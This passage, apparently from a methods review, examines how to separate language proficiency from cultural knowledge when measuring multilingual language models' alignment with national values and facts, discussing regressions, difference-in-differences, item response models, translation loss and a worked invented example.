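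Part of the relationship between self-consistency and alignment is arithmetic. If every model has a true correlation of 0.60, then by the formula given earlier for random errors, raising reliability from 0.40 to 0.60 raises the measured correlation from 0.38 to 0.46. That is a slope of about 0.43, close to the bottom of the published range, even though all the models in the example represent the culture equally well.

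Rystrøm and colleagues included self-consistency to keep reduced noise from looking like cultural adaptation. But weak language skill is one cause of noise, so self-consistency may be a mediator, a factor through which proficiency affects the score. If so, holding it constant removes that part of proficiency's effect.

Suppose a developer raises a model's Danish benchmark score by 0.20. The model's self-consistency rises by 0.15, which adds 0.075 to its alignment score if alignment rises by 0.50 per unit of self-consistency. Misreading fewer questions adds another 0.025. The total gain is 0.10, or 0.50 per unit of proficiency. A regression that controls for self-consistency captures only the gain from fewer misread questions, which is 0.025/0.20 = 0.125 per unit of proficiency, so the developer may wrongly conclude that better Danish hardly matters.

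Both regressions are useful, but they estimate different effects. The regression without self-consistency estimates the total effect of better Danish on the score, assuming that nothing else differs. The one that includes it estimates the part of that effect that doesn't come from steadier answers, so reporting both shows how much of it does. But a model can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to language skill, such as training that makes it give the same cautious answer every time. If that training also affects alignment, controlling for self-consistency can introduce a new bias.

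The data also leave out many of the cases where weak language skill would have the largest effect. The researchers discarded replies in the wrong language or format, which left between 111 and 299 of the 300 replies for each model and language. In preliminary tests, they also dropped versions of LLaMA and Mistral that couldn't follow the instructions reliably or always answered in English. The slopes therefore describe models that could already do the task, and they probably understate how much proficiency contributes across all models.

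### Web share and alignment in 2024

Kazemi and colleagues related alignment to the amount of text in each language but did not measure the models' proficiency in it. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo answered 94 World Values Survey questions for 21 country-language pairs, such as Hausa for Nigeria and Greek for Greece. The researchers wrote each prompt in the local language and told the model to reply as a citizen of the country. They averaged three runs and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least 50%.

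The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's error rates were more than five times as high in the languages with the least web content as in those with the most. These models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but other researchers can easily reuse the method and repeat its problems.

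With 21 pairs, the percentages are imprecise. If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 10% to 72% for GPT-4o and 43% to 88% for GPT-4 Turbo. The relationship also depended on the choice of languages, weakening when the researchers removed English, Spanish and Portuguese, which are widely spoken in several countries. They had already left out Mandarin, whose error rate in an earlier analysis was higher than its web share predicted. They gave good reasons, including missing questions and censorship of Chinese text, but removing an outlier usually strengthens a correlation.

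The 50% rule is a bigger problem because it treats the two ends of a scale differently. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model's answer of 3 counts as an error when the population averages 2, because it is off by 50%, but an answer of 5 when the average is 8 does not, because it is off by only 37.5%. Numbering the scale in the opposite direction would reverse both results.

Measuring each miss as a percentage of the survey average can raise error rates in particular countries. Many survey questions ask whether an act is justifiable, with 1 meaning never, so a population that condemns most of the acts has averages near 1, and even small misses count as errors. A model that answers near the middle of the scale would make errors on nearly all these questions and on few questions with high averages. Ethical values was one of three topics on which low-resource languages did noticeably worse, along with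 security and political culture. Kazemi and colleagues tried other cutoffs and found the strongest relationship at around 60%, but changing the cutoff still leaves less room for misses on questions with low averages. Dividing each miss by the length of the scale would fix this.

The study also reports no English prompts about the same countries, except the United States, where English was the local language, so a high error rate in Hausa could mean weak Hausa or little knowledge of Nigerians. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn included English prompts that named each country, so their results can serve as a rough substitute for the missing control. The table below compares their correlations with the web shares for the eight non-English-speaking countries whose languages appear in both studies.

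| Country | Main language's share of websites | Correlation with the population, English prompt naming the country |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.4% | 0.85 |
| Japan | 4.5% | 0.74 |
| Russia | 4.1% | 0.46 |
| Brazil | 3.7% | 0.40 |
| Turkey | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| Iran | 1.3% | 0.42 |
| China | 1.2% | 0.43 |
| India | 0.04% | 0.20 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.79, even though the models only had to read English. Eight countries are too few for a precise estimate, and the models differ from those in the original study. But the result suggests that much of the relationship between web share and alignment does not depend on how well a model reads the local language. Countries whose languages have a large web presence may also be better covered in English, or have values closer to those a model expresses by default.

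Error rates for Hindi and Swahili were lower than those languages' shares of websites predicted. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that this is because English is common in India and Kenya. If they are right, the models learned about Indians and Kenyans partly from English text, which isn't counted in the share of websites in Hindi or Swahili.

### Why trolley problems gave a different answer

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) found almost no relationship between alignment and the size of a language. The researchers gave 19 models short dilemmas in 107 languages, in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The dilemmas measured six preferences, such as saving the young over the old or people over pets. The researchers then calculated the distance between the model's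 preferences and those of participants in a large online experiment.

They then correlated this distance with the number of speakers of each language. The 19 correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest match on average, had a distance of 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish, and 0.58 in both English and Icelandic.

The number of speakers is a poor substitute for the amount of text, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Among the 21 languages that Kazemi and colleagues used, the number of native speakers correlates at 0.53 with the logarithm of web share. Their result for GPT-4o corresponds to a correlation of 0.66 between web share and error. If only web share affected error, the number of speakers should still correlate with error at about 0.66 × 0.53 = 0.35 in absolute terms. A correlation that large would normally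 be detectable with 107 languages.

The selection of languages may matter more. In the survey study, many languages with little web content come from poorer countries whose values are far from American ones. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for national income or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries. Icelandic and Luxembourgish have few speakers, but they are spoken in rich European countries. Including such languages weakens the link between a language being small and the models representing its culture badly.

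The tasks also differed in what they required of a model. The 460 English dilemmas use only 61 different words, so a model with limited command of a language may still understand them. They don't name a country or require the model to predict how its people would answer. A model can therefore do the task without knowing anything about the language's speakers, and its score depends largely on whether its usual preferences happen to resemble theirs.

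Weak comprehension may even have made some models match people better. GPT-4o mini was the worst match because it tended to choose the same side every time, whereas people were divided. Random guesses could have brought its answers closer to theirs, as in the earlier example of an evenly split population. The available checks give this explanation limited support. In all models but GPT-3, at least 94% of choices stayed the same when the two options swapped places, so guessing by position was uncommon overall. Because that figure is an average, guessing could still have been more common in a few languages.

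Translation errors could also have obscured a relationship. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate and collected ratings of the translations for 44 of the languages. Most were rated good, but Amharic, Polish, Latin and Albanian averaged 2.5 or less out of 5. Only one person rated the Polish version, so its low score may reflect the rater more than the translation.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Models may know less about populations whose languages have little text, yet answer a simple dilemma that doesn't require this knowledge as well in those languages as in others. Neither result measures how much weak language skill lowers an alignment score.

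### When adjustment helps and when it removes the effect

A model trained on text in a language learns both the language and something about the people who wrote the text. Learning the language affects how well the model reads questions and writes answers, while learning about the people affects whether its answers about them are right. Proficiency and cultural knowledge therefore tend to rise together, and both raise the alignment score. A country's wealth can also confound the comparison, because richer countries produce more text and often have values closer to a model's default answers.

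Which covariates belong in the regression depends on the question.

| Question | Adjust for | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know less about Egyptians than about Germans, apart from its weaker Arabic? | Proficiency, measured without local knowledge | Tests of idioms, law or customs |
| Would more Hausa text improve alignment with Nigerians? | National wealth, cultural distance from the model's default | Proficiency, cultural knowledge, self-consistency |
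| Would better Hausa alone raise the score? | Cultural knowledge, amount of text | Self-consistency |

Proficiency is a confound in the question about Egyptians but a mediator in the question about adding Hausa text, because the text would help partly by improving the model's Hausa. Controlling for proficiency would leave only the text's benefit from teaching the model more about Nigerians. If the researcher also controlled for cultural knowledge, the text might appear to have no effect.

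Adjustment is also incomplete when the measure of proficiency is imprecise. Suppose weak Arabic causes the entire 0.20 gap between two countries' scores. If only 60% of the variation in benchmark scores reflects real differences in proficiency, a regression will typically remove about 0.12 of the gap and leave 0.08. A researcher who trusts the adjustment will attribute the remainder to culture. Adjusting for a benchmark that also tests local knowledge creates the opposite risk, since it can remove a real difference in knowledge along with the language gap.

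A crossed design makes the regression easier to defend. For each model and country, the researcher prompts in English and the local language, names the country in both, and calculates:

local score − English score = *c* + *d* × (local proficiency − English proficiency) + error

Subtracting the English score removes any influence that affects both prompts equally, such as the country's wealth or how typical its values are. Suppose the local score is 0.10 lower, proficiency is 0.20 lower and the estimated slope *d* is 0.40. Weaker language skill then accounts for 0.08 of the gap. The other 0.02 comes from error and the constant *c*. This constant combines the average effects of translation, the language cue and knowledge that the model can access more easily in one language. The proficiency tests must be equivalent in the two languages, which rules out averages like those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

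### Why a few languages are not enough

A claim about languages needs data from many languages. Running more prompts in each language makes the individual scores more precise but doesn't increase the number of languages being compared. With four languages, a simple correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten it has to exceed 0.63, and with 21, 0.43.

Comparing models within a language, as Rystrøm and colleagues did, avoids some of this difficulty because the population, questions and translation stay the same while proficiency varies. But the comparison is then limited by the number of models, and models that differ in proficiency usually also differ in size and training.

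Separating the effects of proficiency and cultural knowledge takes even more data because the two are closely related. If they correlate at 0.90 across languages, the standard error of each estimated effect is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were unrelated, so getting the same precision would take roughly five times as many languages. The most useful languages to add are those where the two differ sharply, such as one in which a model scores high on proficiency but low on knowledge of the speakers' culture. Without such languages, the regression still produces an adjusted estimate, but that estimate depends on the assumption that effects are linear.

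Researchers can check for this by leaving out one language at a time and refitting the regression. They should also plot proficiency against cultural knowledge, measuring knowledge with the English prompts that name each country. If all the points lie close to one line, the data can't separate the two explanations.

### Changing what the model reads

Training experiments can separate the explanations more directly, because the researcher decides what text the model sees. In ordinary comparisons, the amount of Hausa text is correlated with Nigeria's wealth and with how much others write about Nigerians. If a researcher trains two copies of one model and gives only one of them extra Hausa text, neither Nigeria's wealth nor the amount others write about Nigerians can explain a difference between the copies.

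The further training behind AceGPT was an intervention of this kind, but it mixed language skill with knowledge of Arab societies. The change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o is even harder to interpret. OpenAI changed how the model divides text into units, which cut the number needed for a sample of Hindi from 90 to 31. That might help a model process Hindi without teaching it anything about Indians. Kazemi and colleagues found that the error rate for low-resource languages improved by 10 percentage points relative to high-resource ones, but part of that improvement came from errors increasing in some high-resource languages, particularly English. They also suspect that OpenAI added new training data, so the gain can't be attributed to language processing alone.

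The experiment proposed earlier, with one copy trained on Arabic science textbooks and another on English text about Egypt, needs two more copies. One would be trained on both kinds of text, and the other on the same amount of unrelated English. All four would then answer questions about Egypt in both languages. If the textbooks raise the score only with Arabic prompts, weak Arabic was at least part of the problem. If only the English text about Egypt helps, and it helps in both languages, the model mainly lacked knowledge of Egypt.

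The researcher should confirm that the textbooks improved the model's Arabic without giving it information about Egyptian opinion. Repeating the training with different random starting points would show how much the scores vary by chance. With small open models, this experiment may take fewer resources than assembling enough languages for a convincing regression, though the result would apply directly only to the model and language tested.

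## Subtracting the language gap on culture-neutral questions

A researcher who can't retrain a model can still estimate how much its weaker skill in a language lowers its scores, by asking it questions that have nothing to do with culture. Suppose a model answers 80% of physics and arithmetic questions correctly in English and 65% in Farsi. On questions about Iranian life, it scores 60% in English and 55% in Farsi. The neutral questions suggest that using Farsi lowers the model's score by 15 points whatever the subject. Its score on Iranian life was only 5 points lower in Farsi, which is 10 points better than that gap would predict. Perhaps the model draws on knowledge about Iran in Farsi that it doesn't use in English.

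Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Here and below, each gap is the local-language score minus the English score:

adjusted gap = cultural gap − neutral gap = −5 − (−15) = +10

The calculation is only valid if weak Farsi does equal damage to both kinds of question.

### Everyday facts in seven languages

*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on everyday facts about different cultures, such as the age at which children start preschool. It varied the language of the questions separately from the culture they covered, using 500 questions from BLEnD for each pairing of a language and a country or region. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about Chinese life in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher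 on questions about Indonesian life in Indonesian than in English. On questions about Iranian life, they scored 0.95 points lower in Farsi than in English.

These are raw cultural gaps, so weak comprehension could have cancelled out a real advantage of Farsi in the Iranian figure. Ying and colleagues attribute that figure to models such as Bloomz-7B, which had little or no training in Farsi. They didn't subtract a neutral gap, but their appendix gives scores for three of the models on one translated test each of arithmetic and general knowledge. The table shows the change in score from English, in percentage points.

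| Model | Arithmetic, Chinese | General knowledge, Chinese | General knowledge, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −16.9 | −9.9 | −12.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −3.3 | −9.4 | −9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 |

The general knowledge test gives a rough adjusted gap for Chinese of 8.8 + 9.9 = 18.7 points. This sum combines results from eight models with results from three, and short-answer results with multiple-choice ones. The arithmetic test gives a similar total of 16.9, but the choice of test matters a great deal for individual models, since Llama lost far more on arithmetic than on general knowledge, while Qwen lost far less.

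Questions about American life, which Ying and colleagues also asked in every language, aren't a neutral baseline, because English is the local language of the United States. A model that does worse on them in Chinese may be both weaker in Chinese and less able to retrieve knowledge about Americans in that language. Subtracting the whole drop in performance would then exaggerate how much Chinese helps with questions about China.

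### Three gaps and an item response model

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) carried out the full subtraction for 13 languages and 79 models. Their neutral questions, 2,058 per language, were items that people had marked as needing no cultural knowledge in Global-MMLU, an exam-style test translated from English. The cultural questions came mostly from local exams, and native speakers kept only those that required knowledge of the place. This left 1,000 questions for Chinese but only 73 for Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English. Every cultural prompt named the country in both languages, so the prompt's language added little information about which country was meant.

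For each model and language, the researchers calculated three gaps:

- neutral gap = ability on neutral questions in the local language − ability on them in English
- cultural gap = ability on cultural questions in the local language − ability on them in English
- adjusted gap = cultural gap − neutral gap

The paper calls these GlobalGap, LocalGap and KnowledgeGap. "Ability" comes from an item response model, a tool from educational testing that separates how good a test-taker is from how hard the questions are. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty. Only the difference between them matters:

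chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit lower. The units are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong.

Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so a computer starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the predicted chances fit the actual answers as well as possible. A question that most models miss ends up with a high difficulty. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues fixed the average difficulty at zero.

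In their version, a model has a separate ability for each combination of question type and language, but a question is equally difficult in both languages, so its difficulty cancels out of each gap. If a model's ability is 1.0 in English and 0.2 in Telugu, its log-odds on a question of difficulty 0.5 are 0.5 and −0.3. The difference is 0.8 whatever the question's difficulty.

The estimated abilities correlated with plain accuracy at 0.996 on average, so the item response model mainly changes the units. This is useful because the same loss of ability lowers accuracy by a different number of percentage points depending on the starting score. The average neutral gap was −0.79. A model that scores 70% in English has log-odds of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, and subtracting 0.79 leaves 0.06, or about 51%. A model that scores 90% in English would fall only to 80%.

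### A local advantage almost everywhere

| Resource level | Languages | Neutral gap | Cultural gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least text) | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Farsi, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, subtracting the neutral gap from the cultural gap gives −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. A model that answers 60% of the cultural questions correctly in English would score 31% in Telugu or Nepali if the local language hurt its performance as much as it does on neutral questions. The cultural gap implies a score of 53%.

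The neutral gap was never positive in the main results, and the adjusted gap was positive for 98% of model-language pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages generally give better access to cultural knowledge, but that weak proficiency hides this advantage.

The neutral gap shrank as the resource level rose (a correlation of 0.84), and the cultural gap moved in favour of the local language (0.69). The adjusted gap showed no clear trend (−0.30). With 13 languages, that correlation is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a weak positive one.

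The cultural gap averaged only −0.04 across the 13 languages, so nearly all of the average adjusted gap of about 0.75 comes from subtracting the neutral gap. If the neutral questions exaggerate how much using the local language lowers performance on cultural questions, the adjusted gap will be too large by the same amount.

### Frontier, regional and adapted models

The four commercial models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest language gaps on culture-neutral questions. They also did better on most cultural questions in the local language before any adjustment. This fits the idea that better proficiency reveals an advantage for the local language. But these models wrote out their answers, while Zhang and colleagues scored the open models by the probability each model gave each option, which complicates the comparison.

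Models tend to do especially well in the language of the country where they were built. The average adjusted gap in Chinese was 1.44 for six Chinese models and 0.74 for the others. In Arabic, it was 1.25 for two models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 for the others.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models that developers had adapted to one language through further training. The changes in the table are relative to the average general-purpose model in the same language.

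| Model | Language | Neutral gap (change) | Cultural gap (change) | Adjusted gap (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri-8B | Greek | −0.44 (+0.33) | +0.39 (+0.65) | +0.83 (+0.32) |
| Meltemi-7B | Greek | −0.47 (+0.30) | +0.48 (+0.74) | +0.94 (+0.44) |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Polish | −0.41 (+0.25) | +0.75 (+0.64) | +1.16 (+0.40) |
| PersianMind | Farsi | −0.55 (+0.34) | +0.14 (+0.18) | +0.69 (−0.16) |
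| AceGPT-v2-8B | Arabic | −0.23 (+0.52) | +0.31 (+0.36) | +0.54 (−0.16) |

All five models did better on cultural questions in the local language than in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra training added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish, but mainly improved language skill in Farsi and Arabic. That may be right, but a gap can also shrink because a model's English got worse. Comparing all four scores, not just the gaps, between each adapted model and the model it started from would show whether that happened. The Farsi difference of −0.16 is also about the size of its standard error, because it is based on only 185 cultural questions.

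*MSQA* (2026), a test of local facts, makes a similar comparison but has no culture-neutral questions. CroissantLLM, a small model built with a focus on French, scored 13.10 on the French questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, scored 3.57. The researchers describe this result as trend evidence, not a controlled experiment. CroissantLLM may know more about France or may just be better at French, and testing both models on culture-neutral questions in French would help show which.

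### A positive adjusted gap can hide missing knowledge

Zhang and colleagues also infer that weaker local-language performance often comes from limited proficiency rather than missing cultural knowledge. The adjusted gap can't establish this because it measures the difference between two languages, not how much a model knows in either. A model that knows almost nothing about Nepal in English and slightly more in Nepali would have a positive gap.

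*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) looked for missing knowledge directly. Its test contains over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, with English translations by GPT-5.5. The researchers counted the regional questions on which 23 models together did no better than chance in either the original language or English. These made up 13.6% of the total, but 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria. Improving the models' Twi or Hausa alone is unlikely to fix those answers, because the models fail in English too.

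In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), eight models wrote free-form answers to questions in English and in Igbo, a Nigerian language. For six of them, two measures of cultural knowledge didn't change significantly with the language. The researchers conclude that the models already lacked the knowledge in English and that Igbo prompts separately made their answers less fluent. Subtracting the language gap can mislead in a case like this. If a culture-neutral test penalized clumsy Igbo, it would show a large loss, and subtracting that loss would make the models seem to know more about the culture in Igbo than in English, which their answers about culture don't show.

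### Does the language cost the same on both kinds of question?

Neutral exam questions and cultural ones differ in vocabulary, length and the reasoning they require, so a model's weak Telugu may well lower its scores on one kind more than the other. The effect of language also varies among cultural questions. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology. They scored higher in English than in the local language on Greek myths, by 24 percentage points, and on Egyptian myths, by 18. On Chinese and Finnish myths, they scored higher in the local language, by 7 and 6 points. The researchers link this to the language in which scholars have mainly documented each tradition. A positive adjusted gap therefore applies to the particular questions tested, and a test with more ancient mythology might have produced a negative gap for Greek.

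The item response model also assumes that all questions have the same discrimination, meaning that they separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Suppose weak Telugu lowers a model's ability by 0.80 on all questions, but the cultural questions have only 60% of the neutral ones' discrimination. The log-odds then fall by 0.80 on neutral questions and 0.48 on cultural ones. Subtraction gives an adjusted gap of +0.32, even though Telugu provided no advantage.

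Guessing causes a similar error. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%, but the Rasch model doesn't account for this. For Telugu and Nepali, it predicts that an AI model scoring 50% in English would fall to 23% if the neutral penalty applied in full, which is worse than guessing.

Cultural questions are often harder, so scores on them have less room to fall. Suppose a model scores 70% on neutral questions and 45% on cultural ones in English, and the local language lowers its log-odds of knowing the answer by 0.79 on both. Allowing for lucky guesses, its scores in the local language will be 55% and 36%. Under the Rasch model, these drops correspond to gaps of −0.63 and −0.39. Subtracting the neutral gap from the cultural one gives an adjusted gap of +0.24 instead of zero.

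This happens with real scores too. In INCLUDE-2.0, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.5% on neutral questions in the original languages and 53.8% in English. On questions about little-documented local matters, it scored 29.5% in the original languages and 35.4% in English. The adjusted gap is 0.39 in plain log-odds, but only 0.21 after correcting all four scores for the one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

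Zhang and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only models that scored above 35% on every set of questions. That threshold is still close to what guessing would score. With 75 cultural questions in Polish, chance alone moves a score by five or six points, so some borderline models will have passed by luck in Polish, which would make the local language look slightly better. The threshold also excludes the models with the weakest language skill, so the results don't cover them.

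Some item response models include discrimination and guessing. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared these with the Rasch model, partly on 400 Global-MMLU questions in seven languages. Discrimination estimates agreed poorly between languages, and guessing estimates agreed only moderately, so a more complex model won't necessarily give a more reliable adjusted gap. Refitting the data with one would still be a useful check.

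Dhar and colleagues also tested whether translated questions keep the same difficulty, as Zhang's model assumes. For each language, they used the questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable as a reference and measured how far the difficulty of the others had shifted from English. On average, 31.8% of the Global-MMLU questions had become significantly easier or harder, and in Swahili 69% had. The average shift was 1.50 log-odds, and difficulty was more stable in science and medicine than in other subjects. They tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the shifts may differ for frontier models.

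Such shifts do little harm if some questions get easier and others get harder by similar amounts. A translation that makes every question slightly harder is a bigger problem. The method used by Dhar and colleagues can't detect it, because the reference questions shift too, and in Zhang's model it will show up as weak ability in the language.

### Translation in opposite directions

Zhang and colleagues took neutral questions written in English and translated into the local language, and cultural questions written in the local language and translated into English. This creates a problem that their paper doesn't discuss. Translation usually loses something, so each set is probably easier in the language in which it was written. The loss makes the local language look worse on neutral questions and better on cultural ones. Subtraction adds the two errors together:

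adjusted gap = true local advantage + loss in the neutral questions + loss in the cultural questions

If each loss were 0.20 log-odds, the two together would account for 0.40 of the average adjusted gap of 0.75. To account for the whole gap, they would have to average about 0.38, enough to lower a score from 70% to about 61%. Familiarity with the questions could have the same effect, because many were already public in their original language and models may have seen them during training.

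Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions and found serious errors in 0% to 7% of them, depending on the language. The researchers kept only the questions with the top rating. This removes questions whose meaning changed, but it won't catch every small loss, such as a festival's name in an unusual English spelling. The researchers didn't report a similar check of the neutral questions.

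Other tests of local knowledge have the same difficulty. In *CulturALL* (2026), accuracy was about 8 points lower with English translations (36.40%) than with the original questions, and the researchers suspect that translation removed cultural nuance. *MultiLoKo* (2025) found that, for most of its languages, models answered local questions better in the original language. Both results could mean that the local language helped or that the English version was worse.

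INCLUDE-2.0 offers a better test, because people wrote both its neutral and its regional questions in the local language. Any translation loss therefore affects only the English versions and should largely cancel out when the two kinds of question are compared. The table below shows accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English, in percentage points, averaged over models from the published scores. "Documented" questions cover regional facts that are easy to find in English, such as major historical events. "Embedded" questions cover things recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk customs.

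| Models | Neutral gap | Documented gap | Embedded gap | Documented, adjusted | Embedded, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 frontier models | +2.1 | +2.1 | +8.5 | 0.0 | +6.4 |
| 19 open models | −9.5 | −10.2 | −1.9 | −0.7 | +7.6 |

The frontier models did slightly better in the original language even on neutral questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English. A model is unlikely to read 91 languages better than English, so the English translations probably lowered its score, or it had seen some of the original exams. In Zhang's data, where the questions were translated from English, models scored higher in English on neutral questions. The models and questions also differed, but this reversal is what we would expect if the objection were right.

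After adjustment, the local language has no advantage on well-documented facts and a moderate one on embedded knowledge. For the frontier models, the embedded advantage is about 0.26 in log-odds, roughly a third of Zhang's average. Even this estimate may be too high, because a folk custom is harder to translate than a physics problem. Romanou and colleagues say that translation quality could contribute to such patterns and that nobody fully checked the English versions. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into types, and it agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time on a sample of 100.

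The choice of measure can reverse the result. Romanou and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and counted how many it got wrong in the original language. Qwen3-32B got 32.7% of those regional questions wrong and 26.9% of the neutral ones, which suggests that the original language hurts more on regional questions. Net accuracy suggests the opposite, because it was 3.0 points lower in the original language than in English on regional questions and 7.3 points lower on neutral ones.

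Lucky guesses probably explain some of this. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, luck would account for about a quarter of its correct English answers on regional questions but only an eighth on neutral ones. Most lucky answers won't be repeated in another language. The measure also ignores questions that the model gets right only in the original language.

A researcher can reduce the translation problem by using neutral questions, half originally written in English and half in the local language, and averaging the two gaps. If translation lowers performance by about the same amount in each direction, the losses cancel. For the cultural questions, the researcher can translate the English version back into the local language and use the result as the local version, so that both versions have been through translation, as in the control that Won and Hu used for advice.

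The earlier check, comparing countries that share a language, also works here and doesn't require neutral questions. In INCLUDE-2.0, the gap on Arabic regional questions was +0.1 points for Egypt and −2.6 for Morocco. Weak Arabic is unlikely to explain that difference, although the exams may differ in style and translation quality.

### From facts to values

Each of these tests has correct answers. On a values survey, only the prediction task does, so subtraction makes sense mainly there.

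Physics questions are a poor baseline for a values survey because they don't use rating scales or words such as "justifiable". A better baseline would keep the survey questions but ask about an invented country whose opinions the prompt describes. The model then needs to understand the language and the scale, but doesn't need to know anything about a real culture.

1. For each survey question, write a short description of opinion in the invented country, such as "Most people accept divorce, but a sizeable minority condemn it."
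2. Ask several speakers of each language to mark on the survey's scale where the average answer would fall. Their marks provide the target.
3. Choose descriptions whose targets are close to the real country's averages, since guessing produces larger errors when opinion is extreme.
4. Write half of the descriptions in English and half in the local language, then translate each into the other.
5. Ask the model about the invented country and the real one, in both languages and with the same settings.

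Suppose the model's average distance from the target for the invented country is 0.05 in English and 0.12 in the local language, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the real country, the distances are 0.18 and 0.20. Switching to the local language adds 0.07 for the invented country, where no cultural knowledge is needed, but only 0.02 for the real one. The model's local-language answers about the real country are therefore 0.05 closer to the target than its language skill would predict. But the descriptions of the invented country make those prompts longer, which may exaggerate the effect of weak language skill. Adding a paragraph of similar length and difficulty to the prompts about the real country would help correct for this.

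Noise reduces correlations, such as the rank correlation that Rystrøm and colleagues used, by a proportion rather than a fixed amount, so the adjustment for language should also be proportional. Suppose the correlation for the invented country is 0.95 in English and 0.76 in the local language, a reduction of 20%. If the real country's correlation is 0.50 in English, the same reduction would give 0.40. An observed 0.44 is therefore 0.04 better than expected. Plain subtraction would give (0.44 − 0.50) − (0.76 − 0.95) = +0.13, more than three times as much.

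No published study seems to have applied this method to a values survey. Sukiennik and colleagues asked models about each of 20 countries in all 20 languages, so their data could support a related calculation. The baseline for each language could be how well the models match the other 19 countries when prompted in that language. But questions about those countries aren't culture-neutral. A Hindi prompt about Brazil may pull the answers towards India, which would make the models look worse in Hindi than they are and exaggerate Hindi's advantage for India.

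The closest results for norms come from Eriksson and colleagues. When they asked about societies in the local survey language instead of English, the four models' errors within a society fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale five points wide. This raw gap favours the local language. If the models' weak skill in that language also increased their errors, the adjusted gap would be larger, but we can't check this without a neutral test in the same format.

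Measurement noise is a bigger obstacle for values than for facts. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether a dozen models' apparent positions among 88 countries could be distinguished from random variation and the effects of wording, and found that often they could not. An adjusted gap combines four scores, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of a single score. Matching the precision of a single score then takes four times as many answers or questions, depending on where the noise comes from.

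Local languages may also help less with values than with local facts. A model can learn about a village custom mainly from people who write about it in their own language, but national opinion on divorce or religion also appears in English, in news reports, academic papers and the published survey results. In that respect it resembles the well-documented facts in INCLUDE-2.0, for which the adjusted advantage of local languages was close to zero.

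## A worked comparison, from raw scores to a verdict

This example uses an invented model and two invented countries, A and B, each with its own main language. A researcher has 104 questions from a values survey. For each question, she asks the model five times to predict each country's average answer, both in English and in the local language. Every prompt names the country, and the local-language prompts use the official survey wording. The model gives usable replies to 100 of the questions in every condition. For those 100, she correlates the model's average predictions with the survey averages.

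| Invented results | Correlation with the survey | Reliability | Correlation corrected for noise | Culture-neutral questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, English | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 85% |
| Country A, local language | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 64% |
| Country B, English | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 85% |
| Country B, local language | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 82% |

Based on the raw correlations alone, the model seems to represent both countries' values worse in their own languages, by 0.12 for A and 0.20 for B. The two gaps have different causes.

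### The order of the checks

The researcher counts unusable replies first because they determine which questions enter every later calculation. She then estimates noise, which requires only the answers she already has. If noise accounts for the whole gap, nothing remains for the other checks to explain. Noise also limits what those checks can show, since a model whose answers vary between runs will seem to react to a new translation even if the wording makes no difference.

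She uses culture-neutral questions next because ready-made tests exist. A second translation requires translators, and a comparison with a neighbouring country requires another survey, so she does these only if a gap remains. A native speaker's read-through of the questionnaire is quick enough to do before any of this.

### Country A: the gap disappears

Dividing each correlation by the square root of its reliability gives 0.52/√0.90 = 0.55 in English and 0.40/√0.55 = 0.54 in A's language. The gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.01.

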